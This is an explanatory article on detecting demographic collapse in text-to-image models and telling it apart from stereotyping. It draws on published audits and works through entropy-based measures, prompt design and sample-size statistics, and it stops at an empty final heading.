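# Demographic collapse in text-to-image models: how to detect it and tell it from stereotyping

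## What demographic collapse is

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image to generate 1,600 pictures of an unspecified person. Face-analysis software classified 1,535 of them, about 96%, as White.

A text-to-image model, such as Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, produces an image from a written description called a prompt. The model has undergone demographic collapse when it keeps drawing almost the same kind of person across many prompts that leave the person's appearance open. The term is not standard. In everyday English it means a steep fall in a country's population, and image-model researchers use other names for the failure. Google's technical report *Imagen 3* (2024) counts prompts with "homogeneous outputs", Balestri writes of "demographic defaults", and *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) has a category called "bias in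 default generation" for models that favour one gender when the prompt names none.

### One prompt, many images

Many text-to-image models are diffusion models. In training, engineers add noise to real images and adjust a neural network until it can predict that noise from the noisy image and its description. Making a new picture runs the process backwards. The program starts from pure random noise, and the network removes a little of it at each step, steered by the prompt, until a clean image remains. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in this way with 28 steps. The prompt stays the same from one run to the next and the starting noise does not, so two runs give two different images. (The number from which the computer generates the noise is the seed; a new seed means new noise.)

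Some other generators are autoregressive, meaning they build their output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes GPT-4o, which can output images as well as text, as autoregressive. These models also involve chance, in the choice of each piece.

A prompt determines a distribution, meaning a range of possible images, each with some probability of being generated. Let *p*(*g* | *c*) be the probability that an image made for prompt *c* shows a person of group *g*. Demographic collapse is a property of *p*, and a single image provides almost no information about *p*. If "a person" yields a man, the model might draw only men, or it might draw men half the time. Detecting collapse therefore requires a batch of images, and a small batch can mislead. A model that draws men half the time will still produce four men in a row in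 one of every sixteen batches of four, on average, since 0.5⁴ = 1/16.

A set of generated images can be faulty even when each image is fine on its own. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times, and all 20 images showed someone apparently white, male and young. DALL·E first expands a short prompt into a longer one, but the expanded prompts did not mention ethnicity, gender or age, so the sameness arose later, when the model turned the text into an image. Any one of these images is acceptable, because some successful people are young white men, but Baum and Villasenor think the images should show a diverse set of people in the aggregate. The example is not a pure case of collapse, because "successful" names a trait, and stereotyping, where the group drawn depends on the role or trait in the prompt, could have produced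 the same 20 images.

### Open prompts

Text can omit things that a picture has to show. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) points out that any description of reasonable length leaves out most of what a viewer would see, such as the light source, the texture of a carpet, or the side of the car the steering wheel is on. An English sentence can likewise mention "a boss addressing workers" without giving the boss's gender, but a realistic picture of the boss's face will almost always suggest one.

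An open prompt asks for a person without specifying gender, race, skin tone or age. "A person" and "a doctor" are open prompts. Many prompts are only partly open. For example, "an elderly woman" specifies age and gender but leaves race open.

The model must fill in details that the prompt leaves out, and it does so during generation. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about an unfinished image by reading the diffusion model's internal activity. Some questions concerned details that the prompt had never mentioned, such as the colour of the letter in an image made for "capital letter a", which was dark green. Between the sixth and twenty-first steps, the language model's accuracy rose little on scene layout and lighting, which suggests that the diffusion model establishes these early. Accuracy rose considerably on clothing, hair and colour, which is consistent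 with those details forming gradually.

Hutchinson and colleagues describe two policies for handling an open prompt. Under "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the picture stays as vague as the text, for instance by showing a stick figure or a person facing away from the viewer. Under "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system returns a set of images that covers the possible readings, so a request for "a boss" returns images of many different people. They expect the second policy to be more practical wherever a system can return several images. Collapse counts as a failure under this second policy. Hutchinson and colleagues concede that the policy leaves open the hard question of which range of possibilities the set should cover.

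*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls filling the gap "attribute hallucination". Its examples are a doctor who is consistently a man in a white coat and a wedding cake that is always tall, tiered and white. The term is too broad here because it covers any attribute that the prompt does not imply, so a batch of doctors with an even mix of men and women would contain as many hallucinated genders as a batch of men. A model can hardly avoid supplying some gender in a realistic picture, so the failure is supplying the same one nearly every time.

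### Perceived attributes

The people in generated images do not exist. *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, notes that fictive humans have "no inherent gender or ethnicity", but that viewers still read features of the image as social markers. Researchers therefore speak of perceived attributes, meaning the gender, race, skin tone or age that a viewer or a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) assigns to the figure.

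Under the annotation guide in *A Friendly Face* (2023), annotators mark an image "female" if it depicts someone who "would likely be perceived as female/feminine". Separate options cover a figure who could pass as either or neither, and one whose face is out of sight. Annotators label skin colour and age in the same way. Software usually offers fewer options. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that returns only "male" or "female", so its test could not detect an absence of androgynous figures. The paper treats the classifier's output as a measure of how models encode gender visually, not of anyone's identity. Likewise, "96% White" in the Gemini case refers to the labels that one program gave to 1,600 generated faces.

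### Collapse across prompts and within one

In demographic collapse, nearly all the people a model draws for open prompts belong to one group, on one or more attributes. In prompt-level collapse, nearly all the people in the images for a single prompt belong to one group, regardless of which group other prompts produce.

A model can collapse completely on each prompt without showing demographic collapse over all prompts. If it draws every nurse as a woman and every builder as a man, its output over equal numbers of both is half female. But a model that collapses over all prompts must more or less collapse on each one too, because the overall share is the average of the shares for each prompt, and an average close to 100% leaves little room for exceptions. The Gemini images came from four wordings with 400 images each, and 65 images in total fell outside the White category. Even if all 65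 had come from one wording, 84% of that wording's images would still have been in the White category.

Kolors, a Chinese model that Wei and colleagues tested, is a real example of the gap between prompts. Its faces were 46% female for an English prompt that asked for a portrait of "a person", but 0.3% female for a Chinese prompt with no gender marker. Testing it only in English would have made it look balanced on gender.

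Kolors also shows that a model can collapse on one attribute but not another. In the English test, for which Wei and colleagues collected 1,000 faces from each of eight models, more than 80% of Kolors's faces were White and 0.3% were Black, but the gender split was nearly even. Alibaba's Qwen-Image showed the opposite pattern. Its faces were 87% male, though it is debatable whether that counts as "near-total", and 20% were Black, slightly above the 17% that the study estimated for the world population.

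Broader comparisons differ on which attribute is most skewed. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight models and found that all except the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5, were fairly balanced on sex and poor on racial diversity. *EmergencyBias* (2026) tested seven mostly newer models on emergency scenes and found that gender was more skewed than age or skin tone. These results do not contradict each other, because the models and scenes differ, but they show that a model balanced on one attribute cannot be assumed to be balanced on another.

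Collapse can favour a group that readers might not expect. In the test by Wei and colleagues, about 90% of the faces from Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT were Asian. NVIDIA's SANA 1.5 drew women 95% of the time and not one Black face in 1,000. The audit behind the Gemini figure covered 3,200 images in all and included a second commercial model. The two models drew White people equally often, but Gemini's people were nearly all women and the other model's were mostly men.

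There is no agreed threshold for how concentrated a batch must be to count as collapsed. *Imagen 3* has the strictest rule, under which a prompt is homogeneous only if every image falls in a single category, so a batch of 99 men and one woman would not count. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) flags a prompt as potentially biased when its entropy, a measure of how evenly images spread over groups, drops below a cut-off that the researchers chose by human evaluation: 0.8 for gender, 1.0 for race and 1.0 for age. If the unit is bits, the only common unit in which a two-way split can reach 0.8, a batch of 76 men and 24 women already falls below the gender cut-off. The result also depends on the choice of categories. *Imagen 3* divides age at 30, so a batch of people between 35 and 80 would count as homogeneous. A batch with 96% of its images in one group is collapsed on any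 sensible reading of "near-total", but somewhere in the eighties it becomes a matter of judgement.

### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is an older machine learning term for when a generator covers only part of its training distribution. A mode is a peak in the data, a kind of example that occurs often. The term arose with generative adversarial networks, an earlier type of image generator in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, notes that the term has since come to be used loosely, at least for language models. For images, *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (2026) defines it as a model putting its probability on a few plausible outcomes and underrepresenting other valid variation in the data.

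Much current work studies a narrower problem, the similarity of images generated from the same prompt. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) reports "a surprising degree of mode collapse" in contemporary models sampled several times with the same text. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls this per-prompt diversity collapse and distinguishes it from the loss of whole kinds of image across a dataset. Its example is a fast model that returns nearly the same cat in sunglasses regardless of the seed.

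Demographic collapse overlaps with mode collapse without being a special case of it. Mode collapse is a shortfall relative to the training data. If 96% of the people in a model's training images were White, a model that reproduced those proportions faithfully would show demographic collapse and no mode collapse at all. Visual sameness is a separate matter too. A batch can vary freely in pose, clothing, background and light while everyone in it is White, and a general measure of image variety could well score that batch as diverse. Near-identical images of a person, on the other hand, nearly always bring prompt-level collapse with them. (Model collapse, a similar phrase, refers to the decline of models that developers train on the output of other models.)

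### Why it matters

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) notes that people use synthetic images in advertisements and presentation slides, and that developers use them to train further models. A group missing from a model's output can therefore be missing from those as well. The software classified nobody in the 1,600 Gemini images as Black or Asian. In the study by Wei and colleagues, four of the eight models never produced a young Black woman, and people over 60 were rare in the output of all eight. Some absences show only in combinations of attributes. For example, 36% of the faces from FLUX-Schnell were female and 9% were Black, but fewer than 2% were young Black women. Rios-Sialer, writing mainly about language models, argues that such narrowing harms minorities first and "impoverishes everyone". That is an argument about culture, and none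 of these image counts measures an effect on viewers. The loss to users is easier to establish. Shi and colleagues note that people often run a prompt several times to see alternatives, and a designer who wants varied faces from a collapsed model has to specify each person's race, age and gender by hand.

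## How collapse differs from stereotyping

Suppose a text-to-image model returns 100 images of chief executives, all of them men. The model may link that job with men, which is stereotyping, or it may draw men for nearly every prompt, which is demographic collapse. The images fit both explanations equally well, so a tester needs images for another prompt, preferably for a job that people associate with women.

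### Four imaginary models

Imagine four models, each of which produces 100 nurses and 100 chief executives. A tester sorts the people into women and men.

| Model | Women among 100 nurses | Women among 100 chief executives | Women among all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Model A draws only men for one job and only women for the other. Model B draws only men for both jobs. Model C draws equal numbers of men and women for each job. Model D leans towards the same stereotype as model A but draws both men and women for each job.

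Entropy puts numbers on these differences. If *p*(*g*) is the share of images that show group *g*, then

H(group) = −Σ *p*(*g*) log₂ *p*(*g*)

A group with no images adds nothing to the sum. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. An even split between two groups has an entropy of 1 bit, and a batch with everyone in one group has an entropy of 0. A 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.88 bits. For Balestri's Gemini images, the split between White people and everyone else has an entropy of about 0.25 bits, so entropy can be above 0 even when the collapse is obvious.

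The tester can calculate entropy in two ways. Pooling all 200 images gives H(group). Calculating it for each prompt separately and taking the average gives H(group given prompt). The difference between the two is the mutual information, I(group; prompt):

H(group) = H(group given prompt) + I(group; prompt)

*An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) describes mutual information as the reduction in one variable's entropy when the other is known. Someone guessing the gender of the person in one of model A's images would be right half the time without the prompt and always right with it, so the prompt supplies one bit of information. For model B, the guess would always be right even without the prompt, so the prompt supplies zero bits.

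| Model | All images together: H(group) | Within prompts: H(group given prompt) | Between prompts: I(group; prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, apply the same identity to image variety in general, using a form of entropy based on similarities between images instead of group labels. They point out that common diversity scores mix variety from the prompts with variety from the model. They compare two sets of DALL·E 3 images of dogs and birds. One set has many breeds for similar prompts, while the other has the same dog and the same bird in many scenes. The common scores rated the set with the repeated animals as more diverse, and the scores that accounted for the prompts reversed the order.

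### What each number misses

Many bias tests compare prompts. *T2IAT* (2023), for example, measures associations between concepts such as gender and science. A test that measures only the differences between prompts captures just the last column of the table, where the fully collapsed model B and the balanced model C both score 0. Its score can also move in the wrong direction. Retraining model A to draw every nurse as a man would improve its score from 1 to 0. Retraining model B to draw women, but only as nurses, would worsen its score even though it had never drawn women before.

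A pooled total has the opposite weakness. It gives models A, C and D the same score of 1, because each draws 100 women and 100 men. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) found that women made up 52.6% of the people that the image generator Ideogram drew across a range of occupations. The share was 98.3% for jobs in which over 90% of Finnish workers are women, and 48.4% for jobs with a balanced workforce. Without that breakdown, the 52.6% total would suggest a model like C.

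The within-prompt figure alone does not distinguish model A from model B either, because both score 0 on it. A zero is also correct for some prompts, such as those that specify the person's gender. A tester therefore has to report both terms on the right-hand side of the identity, which add up to the total.

Collapse and stereotyping can occur together. Model A has complete prompt-level collapse, since each job yields only one gender, and it also has the highest stereotyping score possible with two genders. Demographic collapse across all prompts limits stereotyping on the same attribute, because mutual information cannot exceed the total entropy. If nearly everyone is a man, gender hardly varies, so there is little for the job to explain. This limit applies to each attribute separately, so a model could draw only White people and still draw all its nurses as women and all its executives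 as men.

Skewed defaults and stereotypes also occur together in milder forms. Wei and colleagues found that adding an emotion such as anger or sadness to the prompt changed which groups appeared, in broadly the same way across the models they tested.

### Real models between the extremes

*Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* (Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues, 2025) reports a test close to the imaginary one. In October 2024 the researchers asked three models for 100 faces for each of four hospital leadership roles, and two reviewers labelled the results. They also collected the real gender shares for US hospitals. The table shows their figures for chief executives and chief nursing officers, along with entropies calculated from those figures using two categories, men and everyone else, and giving both roles equal weight.

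| | Men among chief executives | Men among chief nursing officers | All together (bits) | Within prompts (bits) | Between prompts (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney 6.0 | 96% | 7% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| DALL·E 3 | 100% | 46% | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Imagen 3 | 68% | 38% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| US hospitals | 73% | 9% | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

Midjourney resembles model A, and Imagen 3 resembles model D. Role and gender are also clearly linked in real hospitals, so a between-prompt term above zero shows that the group depends on the prompt, not that the model has exaggerated the link. Midjourney's dependence is about twice as strong as the real one, and Imagen 3's is much weaker. DALL·E 3 matches the hospitals almost exactly on this term but draws no female chief executives, which is another reason not to report the term alone.

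DALL·E's within-prompt figure of 0.50 is misleading in a different way. It averages one prompt with no variation and another with an almost even split, so neither prompt's own figure is close to 0.50. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found a similar contrast in four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open family of models, where construction workers were always men but only 35% to 42% of nurses were men. An average over prompts can therefore hide a complete collapse on one of them, so a tester should also keep the figure for each prompt.

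The choice of prompts matters just as much. DALL·E 3 also drew only men as chief financial officers and chief medical officers. On the three roles other than chief nursing officer, it produced 300 men out of 300, so its equation was 0 = 0 + 0, the same as model B's. For chief nursing officer, however, it produced 54 women. The three all-male roles were all in senior management outside nursing, so comparing them with one another could not reveal a stereotype they shared.

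Some models resemble model A even more closely. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six models on hospital professions. All six drew every nurse as a woman, and five of them drew surgeons as men 92% to 100% of the time. Those five would appear to have collapsed onto women if tested only on nurses, and onto men if tested only on surgeons.

The identity also applies when software rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) shows that the entropy for the original prompt equals the average entropy for the reworded prompts plus the mutual information between rewording and image. Suppose a service changes "a nurse" to "a male nurse" half the time and "a female nurse" the other half. The user sees an even mix of men and women, with an entropy of 1 bit, but all of that entropy comes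 from the rewriting. The image model could still draw only women when given "a nurse" unchanged.

### Under-representation, similar faces and repeated faces

Three other problems are easy to confuse with collapse. The mildest is under-representation, where a group appears less often than it should but the batch is still mixed. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) used Stable Diffusion XL, an older model, to generate 10,000 images for the prompt "a photo of a person". Their classifier labelled 47% of the people White, 33% Black, 5% Indian and 3% Asian, and 65% male. Asian people are badly under-represented by almost any standard, but the batch has not collapsed, and its gender entropy is 0.93 bits.

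The paper nevertheless says in its discussion that the "vast majority" of the model's faces are White males. That cannot be true of this batch, because White people of both sexes made up only 47% of it. The same model did have strong stereotypes. At least 90% of the doctors and professors it drew were men, and none of the people it drew for "terrorist" were White. A fairly mixed result for "a person" is therefore weak evidence of how a model will depict people when the prompt names a role or trait.

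Within-group homogenisation means that a model draws the members of one group as too similar to each other, however many of them there are. AlDahoul and colleagues were early to measure it in generated faces. They made 1,000 images for each of six racial groups and converted each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar faces close together. They then compared each face with the others in its group using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings. White faces were the least alike and Middle Eastern faces the most, with an average similarity of 0.61. In a small sample of the Middle Eastern faces that they inspected by eye, the men were all bearded and brown-skinned.

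This is a separate problem from collapse, because the tester fixes the group in advance and group shares don't affect the result. A model could give every racial group an equal share and still draw all its Middle Eastern men with the same beard, or it could draw only White people and make them all look different. AlDahoul and colleagues built two modified models, one to even out the group shares and another to vary the faces within each group.

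The measuring tool can create some of the differences in similarity between groups. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) measured real photographs with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. White faces had an average similarity of 0.573, while Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian faces all scored above 0.62. Because these were real photographs, a generator that produced perfectly realistic variety could still appear to homogenise Asian people under this measure. Comparing two models on the same measure gives better evidence than ranking groups. AlDahoul and colleagues, using a different embedding, found that their modified model lowered the average similarity for the Middle Eastern group from 0.61 to 0.41, so the original model was producing less variety than it could have.

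Homogenisation has persisted in more recent models. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, made 100 images for each of 150 prompts with Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. In all three models, faces that a classifier labelled Black were more alike than those of other groups. Stable Diffusion had the widest range of skin tones but also the most similar faces overall. Imagen also produced few Black people, with only 172 of its roughly 15,000 images labelled Black. Its faces with the darkest skin were much more alike than those in the next band of skin tone, though this comparison rests on only 40 dark-skinned faces.

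A model can go further and draw what looks like the same individual again and again. Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this in images of two to seven people. For FLUX.1 Krea, an open model, 45.8% of images had no two matching faces. The number of distinct faces across all the images was 50.6% of the number of people the prompts requested.

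The DISCO training method gives a model higher rewards for images with desired properties. When it rewarded only differences between faces within the same image, the share of images without duplicates rose to 78.6%, but the number of distinct faces across images stayed almost unchanged, at 50.8% of the people requested. The duplicates were now largely in separate images. The model had also learned to draw too few people, which may have kept the number of distinct faces low. Adding a reward for differences across a batch raised that number to 72.5% of the people requested, and the complete method raised it to 90.6%. Checking images one at a time would have missed the duplicates across images, just as it misses demographic collapse.

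Face reuse and demographic collapse still need separate tests. When Borse and colleagues specified a different ethnicity for each person in a group, the model HiDream still produced only 15.9% as many distinct faces as the prompts requested. Conversely, DISCO rewards different faces, the right number of people and good image quality, but none of these rewards involves race or gender, so a crowd of distinct White men could satisfy all of them.

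### Is collapse only a very general stereotype?

Some researchers would reject the distinction between collapse and stereotyping. They would say that a model that draws White men for "a person" has a stereotype like any other, but about people in general. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, write of "the stereotype of 'person'" in Stable Diffusion. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) also treats a model's defaults as stereotypes, and found the same stereotypes, including a male politician and a Western pub, in four generators.

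The linguistic idea of markedness supports this view. In many pairs of categories, one is the unmarked default and the other carries a mark. For example, "lion" can cover the whole species, while "lioness" adds an ending for the female. Wolfe and Caliskan tested whether CLIP treats social groups this way by having it match photographs of faces to either "a photo of a person" or a caption that named a race. CLIP matched 47.9% of White faces to "a person", but 5% or fewer of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino faces. In similar tests with gender labels, it matched 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women to "a person".

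The pattern extends to pictures without people. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) asked five models for images of objects such as cars, laptops and sofas, with and without a demographic group in the prompt. The images from prompts that named no group were most like those from prompts that named middle-aged or White people, and least like those from prompts that named elderly people or women. This default looks like an assumption about who the objects are for, which is close to the ordinary meaning of a stereotype.

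Markedness is still weaker evidence about image generators than it first appears. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the race test on three sets of faces, and CLIP scored "a person" higher than "a white person" for 51%, 54% and 33% of White faces. The default is therefore real but far from universal, and the test goes from a face to a caption, the opposite direction from image generation. Stable Diffusion XL uses text encoders from the CLIP family for its prompts, yet a third of the people it generated for AlDahoul and colleagues were Black.

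Ghosh and Caliskan tested an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, by comparing 50 images of "a person" with 50 images for each of several more specific prompts. The average similarity was 0.64 for "a man", 0.59 for "a woman" and 0.41 for "a person of nonbinary gender". These scores show a lean towards men, but they don't establish a collapse, because the gap between men and women is small and we can't tell from an average similarity how many of the 50 people were men.

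The objection is right about the harm, since someone who never appears in a model's output has reason to complain whether researchers call the problem collapse or stereotyping. It may also be right about where many defaults come from. In *I don’t see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan list stereotyping and erasure as separate harms, but say that erasure occurs when stereotypes leave little room for anything else about a group.

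However, merging the two categories makes collapse harder to measure. Researchers usually find stereotypes by comparing prompts, and a default shared by every prompt cancels out of the comparison. For example, *Marked Personas* (2023) finds stereotypes in language models' output by looking for words that distinguish descriptions of, say, Asian women from descriptions of White people and of men. Because the method takes White and male as the baseline, it cannot detect how often a model makes an unspecified person a White man. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) also measures from a default, scoring how much a prompt rewriter elaborates on each culture compared with a prompt that names no country. Both methods suit their own purposes, but neither could distinguish model B from model C.

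Mistaking collapse for stereotyping also makes its cause harder to diagnose. In a University of Washington (2023) news release, Ghosh attributes much of the link between "person" and "man" to society having used the two words interchangeably for generations. That is a plausible explanation for a model that draws mostly men, but it cannot explain why SANA 1.5 drew almost only women or why Hunyuan-DiT drew mostly Asian faces. No common stereotype holds that people in general are women. *Beyond the Prompt* similarly separates "rigid stereotypes" in its results, such as the female nurse, from "model-specific skews", such as FLUX drawing 83% of hospital directors as women.

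The two failures also call for different next steps. Model A draws women whenever the prompt says "nurse", so it can draw them, and an investigator would look at how it connects jobs with gender. Model B has drawn no women, so the investigator first has to prompt it for "a female nurse" to find out whether it can, and then look for a cause that affects every prompt.

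## Choosing the prompts and the number of images

An auditor first chooses whether to test a bare model, a programming interface (API) or a consumer product. The results can differ even when the same model generates the images. A bare model is the image generator alone, running on hardware the auditor controls. An API lets the auditor's software send prompts to a company's servers. A consumer product, such as a chat app, puts still more software between the user and the model.

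Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, asked Meta's Emu model for images of a politician through WhatsApp. When they used a Pakistani phone number, 86% of the images contained a Pakistani flag, but the flags were Ghanaian when they used a Ghanaian number. A tester who used only one of these numbers could mistake this for a collapse onto one nationality. They also found that asking OpenAI's API not to rewrite prompts for DALL·E 3 did not stop the rewriting.

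Testing the bare model is more useful for finding a cause because it shows what training produced, whereas testing the product shows what its users see. Many companies do not release their models, so using the API is often the closest an outsider can get to testing the bare model.

### Prompt families

| Family | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bare person | "a person" | The default when the prompt gives no context |
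| Occupation | "a photo of a nurse" | Stereotypes about jobs, and collapse within one job |
| Trait or emotion | "portrait of a friendly person" | Whether character or mood changes who appears |
| Everyday scene | "a person in the alley" | Whether the default holds when the prompt is mostly about something else |
| Group of people | "an agile team in a software engineering company" | Whether people vary within one image |
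| Another language | "a person" in Chinese | Whether the default depends on the language |

Bare person prompts are the most direct test for demographic collapse because they contain the fewest cues. They cannot reveal stereotypes about roles, so an audit also needs prompts that name occupations, which should include jobs with opposite stereotypes. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used ten jobs historically dominated by men and ten historically dominated by women.

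Trait and emotion prompts need a baseline to separate the adjective's effect from the model's default. *A Friendly Face* tested 16 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "poor" and "wealthy", and also generated images for "portrait of a person" with no adjective.

Scenes cover more of what people might ask for. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* used 1,405 activities that US crowdworkers reported doing, along with 737 types of place, 500 objects and 575 occupations. *ContextBias* (2026) placed each role in both related and unrelated settings, which helps show whether a default is tied to the role or to its usual setting. *EmergencyBias* paired emergencies with matching scenes in which nothing was wrong.

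Testers should report results for images of groups separately from results for images of one person. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) compared prompts for one person with prompts for several, using GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4. With both models, gender was more balanced in the group images, and most groups had a mix of skin tones. Pooling the two kinds of prompt could therefore hide a collapse in the images of one person.

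Changing the prompt's language can reveal a collapse, as a Chinese prompt did with Kolors, but the results may not shift in the direction a tester expects. Wei and colleagues found that three other Chinese models, Hunyuan-DiT, Qwen-Image and Wan2.1, generated a larger share of White faces for Chinese prompts than for English ones.

Partly open prompts are useful as well. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) combined 14 terms for race or nationality with two sexes and eight jobs, then ran versions that left out one of the three terms. For example, a prompt for "a female doctor" could reveal a racial collapse among women when a prompt for "a doctor" produces too few women to show it.

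### Synonyms

A test needs more than one wording, because words that seem interchangeable can produce images of very different people. With GPT Image 1.5, Balestri got almost only men for "a human being" and mostly women for "someone".

Synonyms matter most for bare person prompts, which give the model few other cues. *A Large Scale Analysis* used five openings for every prompt: "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague". None of them shifted the overall gender balance much in the five models tested. But an activity, place, object or job followed each opening and gave the model other cues. The comparison also averaged over thousands of prompts, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

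Measuring sensitivity to wording takes many images. *Newer Is Not Fairer* gave each job five wordings, generated 20 images per wording, and calculated the standard deviation of the male share across the five. The average standard deviation rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But if the true share were 50% for every wording, independent batches of 20 images would give a standard deviation of about 11 points by chance. Chance variation is also largest near 50%, so the standard deviation could rise simply because a model had become more balanced.

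### Sessions, seeds and settings

Each image needs a fresh session. In a chat product, earlier messages and images can influence the next one, so 100 requests in one conversation are not 100 separate tests. Balestri ran every request independently.

Each image also needs its own seed, since the same seed, prompt and settings will normally reproduce the same image. On an open model, the tester can choose the seeds and publish a list of them. Many commercial services set the seed automatically. Test reports need to describe clearly how seeds were set. Wei and colleagues, for example, state in one place that all experiments used the seed 1024 and in another that they fixed no seed. Both could be true if they set the seed once at the start of a long run, but readers cannot tell.

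Reusing the same seeds across prompts helps compare two prompts, because each pair of images starts from the same noise, but it also makes the images less independent. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used the same 20 seeds for every job and model.

Next, the tester fixes and records the settings, including the resolution, the number of steps and the guidance. Stronger guidance makes images fit the prompt more closely but usually makes them less varied. *A Large Scale Analysis* used the guidance that each model's developers recommended, from 0 to 7.0, while *Newer Is Not Fairer* used 7.5 for all four of its open models. Recommended settings are usually better for testing what users see.

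Changing a setting just to get steadier results is a mistake, because it alters the behaviour under test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this point about temperature, the setting that controls randomness in language models, and it also applies to guidance in text-to-image models.

The model's exact version and the date belong in the record too, since companies can update a hosted model at any time. Hammad and Sowah found that 82% of the doctors and surgeons generated by DALL·E 3 were women, while an earlier study they cite found 29.7% women among its medical images from the same model. The prompts were not identical, but Hammad and Sowah suspect that OpenAI changed the system between the two studies.

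### How many images of one prompt

Suppose a group has a true share *p* of the people a model draws for one prompt. Each image misses the group with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent images all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that draws a group in 5% of its images would still leave that group out of more than a third of 20-image batches (0.95²⁰ = 0.36).

| Images | Chance of missing a 5% group | Chance of missing a 1% group | Upper 95% bound if a group never appears |
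|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 14% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | below 0.001% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.004% | 0.3% |

A 95% chance of seeing a 1% group at least once therefore takes about 300 images.

The last column gives an upper bound on how common a group could still be if it never appeared in the sample. The bound is the share *p* at which a group would have a 5% chance of being absent from all *n* images, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

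Baum and Villasenor's 20 images of "a successful person", all apparently young white men, are therefore compatible with a model that draws someone else up to 14% of the time. SANA 1.5's 1,000 faces without a Black person are much stronger evidence, putting the bound at 0.3%. (These bounds cover only chance in the sampling. Mistakes in labelling the faces are extra.)

When a group does appear, the tester needs an interval around its share. The usual formula is the observed share *p̂* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), but it fails when the share is near 0% or 100%, as it is in collapse. If all 100 people are men, the interval has zero width, which implies that the model could never draw a woman. With 99 men and one woman, the interval for the men's share runs from 97% to 101%.

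Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated data. With 100 data points, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples were worse. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

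For 99 men out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 94.6% to 99.8%. For 100 out of 100, it runs from 96.3% to 100%, so women could still make up as much as 3.7%. That is slightly above the limit from the rule of three, mainly because the Wilson interval allows for error in both directions and the rule of three in only one.

The Bayesian alternative first treats every share of men from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If *k* of *n* images show men, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution. Bowyer and colleagues consider the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval, the other common choice, wider than necessary.

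### One prompt or many

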